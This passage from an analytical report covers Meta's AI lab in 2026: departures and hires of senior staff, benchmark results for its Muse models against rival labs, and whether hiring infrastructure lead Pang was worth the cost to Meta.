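LeCun and Maher had worked at Meta long before the hiring spree. Their exits may show discontent with the new lab, as LeCun's remarks suggest, but they do not show that Meta failed to keep its expensive recruits. Knight and Mat Velloso are better examples of that failure. Velloso came from Google DeepMind in July 2025 to lead products for software developers and announced his departure at about the same time as Pang, according to Outlook Business. Andrew Tulloch, who had received Meta's largest reported offer, stayed until the autumn of 2026.

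These names are not enough to calculate a retention rate, which would require knowing how many people MSL hired in 2025 and how many of them still work there. Reporters write about a researcher who leaves for OpenAI but have no reason to write about one who stays, so a list built from news stories will always make departures seem more common than they are.

People also moved from OpenAI to Meta. In April 2026, three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre effort, were planning to join Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026), which cited unnamed people. Peter Hoeschele had played a critical role in Stargate, Shamez Hemani had worked on computing strategy and business development, and Anuj Saharan was another leader in OpenAI's computing organisation. Their move came seven weeks after Pang went to OpenAI.

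The three arrivals from OpenAI had different expertise from Pang, however. Stargate aimed to secure data-centre capacity worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which means finding sites, power, chips and money, while Pang had worked mainly on the software that makes such capacity useful. Meta needed both, and the three hires show that it could still recruit senior people from OpenAI after losing him.

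### The lab's models since April 2026

Meta presented the first model from MSL in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark is a reasoning model that also understands images. Unlike Llama, it is not available for public download.

The best independent measure of Muse Spark comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests models from all the major labs and combines each model's results into an "Intelligence Index". Muse Spark scored 52, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. Some of the gain came from switching to a reasoning model, which Maverick was not, but Meta had almost caught up with the leading labs in one release. Muse Spark also needed only 58 million output tokens to complete the tests, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus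 4.6.

Its weak spot was agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps using other software. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, also describes the model as weak at agentic work, as well as at coding. The article says Meta presented the model as confirmation that a redesigned architecture worked and could support larger models.

Meta then released new models quickly. The table gives each one's score on the index at the time.

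| Release in 2026 | Model | Score | Competitors at the time |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 52 | Behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5: 61 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 (62 in a limited preview) | Claude Fable 5.1: 66; Claude Opus 5: 63 |
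| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| 9 November | Muse Ember (small model) | 36 | Claude Haiku 5.5: 36 |

The scores in the column are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. By July the original Muse Spark's score on the index had dropped from 52 to 43, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) explains that the successor's score of 51 was therefore a gain of 8 points in three months. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* repeats the August result, which tied Meta with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for third place among American labs. Two days after publishing the score for Muse Spark 1.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again, adding harder office work and dropping a science test that the best models had mastered.

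The gap to the leading model is a better guide. Muse Spark 1.1 was 9 points behind in July. The preview version of Muse Spark 1.3 was 4 points behind, in third place (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that Muse Wonder Full was 2 points behind in October, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Points are not exactly comparable across versions of the index, but Meta's rank also improved, so the gap did narrow.

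In September the generally available version of Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per test task, compared with $0.95 for OpenAI's equally good GPT-5.6 Sol. But Muse Wonder, the less restricted counterpart to Muse Wonder Full, costs $6.95 per task at its highest setting. That fits the conclusion of LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), a French trade report, that pricing and thin support for business customers hold these models back.

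Meta built Muse Ember, by contrast, for simple jobs that agents repeat all day. It matches Claude Haiku 5.5 but costs $0.14 per task instead of $0.41, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Its main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21.1 percent of questions correctly on a test of facts, mostly because it declined to answer 64 percent of them.

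On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranks second overall. Meta has become a serious competitor since it hired Pang, but as of late 2026 it does not have the best model.

### Pang's share in the results

The dates make it likely that Pang contributed something. Large models take months to prepare and train, so the engineers behind Muse Spark almost certainly used systems that he had overseen. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced the company's October models, says that Meta had begun a "ground-up overhaul" fourteen months earlier and had started by "rebuilding our stack from first principles", meaning all the software and hardware the lab works with. Pang was at Meta for roughly the first half of that period and oversaw much of what needed rebuilding.

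Pang was probably involved in Muse Spark, but that does not establish how much credit he deserves for its success. A model's score also depends on its design, its training data, the reinforcement learning that follows and the number of chips, and Meta changed all of these at about the same time. Infrastructure affects the score mostly indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments and waste less of each training run, but the researchers still have to try the right things. Muse Spark's success would be expected whether Pang did excellent work or did ordinary work alongside good researchers with an enormous budget.

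The later models are even harder to attribute to Pang. Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It credits part of their improvement to larger base models. To support this, its researchers compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, at several levels of reasoning effort, on tasks they had targeted in post-training and tasks they had not. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than Muse Spark's results would have predicted. If Meta is right, scale explains part of the gain, and training at that scale takes good infrastructure. But eight months after Pang left, other people had been running that infrastructure for longer than he had.

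The same reasoning makes it hard to blame him. Muse Spark's poor agentic results may have come from Meta's choice of training tasks, which was not obviously his responsibility. Rebuilding usually takes time to produce results, so the fast progress after February does not show that he had been holding the lab back or that Meta could have done without him.

Meta could answer much of this from its own records. It could compare the share of the chips' maximum speed that went into training, the hours lost to hardware failures and the time researchers waited for chips at three points: before Pang arrived, when he left and six months later. A large improvement by February that lasted would be good evidence that his team's work helped. Even then, it would be hard to separate Pang's contribution from that of his engineers, some of whom may have built AXLearn with him at Apple.

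### Was the hire worth it for Meta?

One reading is that Meta failed to retain Pang and that losing him did it considerable harm. The package was supposed to keep him for several years, but he left after about seven months. OpenAI evidently offered something he preferred to his unvested shares. Each departure does more damage in the small group Zuckerberg wanted than it would in a large department. Meta also lost its head of infrastructure just before its first release. He went to a company with a better model, and he knows in detail how Meta trains its own.

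The other reading is that Meta made a limited bet and got some of what it paid for. Meta probably never paid most of the $200 million. The engineer in the worked example, who keeps the signing bonus, costs Meta $42.5 million. If Meta spends $10 billion a year on computing for training (also an invented figure), his work would cover that cost within a year by raising the useful output of those chips by just over 0.4 percent, which is equivalent to raising chip utilization from 40 to about 40.2 percent. An experienced head of infrastructure could plausibly achieve several times that in seven months, and Meta would keep the improvement after he left.

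The least convincing argument for this reading is that Meta weakened a rival by hiring Pang. Apple lost the head of its models team, and several of his engineers also went to Meta. But Apple was not competing with Meta to build the best large model, and it had been looking for outside help before he left. OpenAI was a direct competitor, so if hiring Pang from Apple counts as a gain for Meta, losing him to OpenAI must count as a loss, and probably a larger one.

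Meta's financial bet on Pang was limited, unless his contract paid out far more at the start than most such contracts do. The package failed to achieve what it was designed to. How much that hurt Meta depends on whether the systems he left behind were as good as he reportedly told his colleagues, and on who took them over. The lab's quick run of releases suggests that his departure did no lasting damage, although the lab might have moved even faster if he had stayed.
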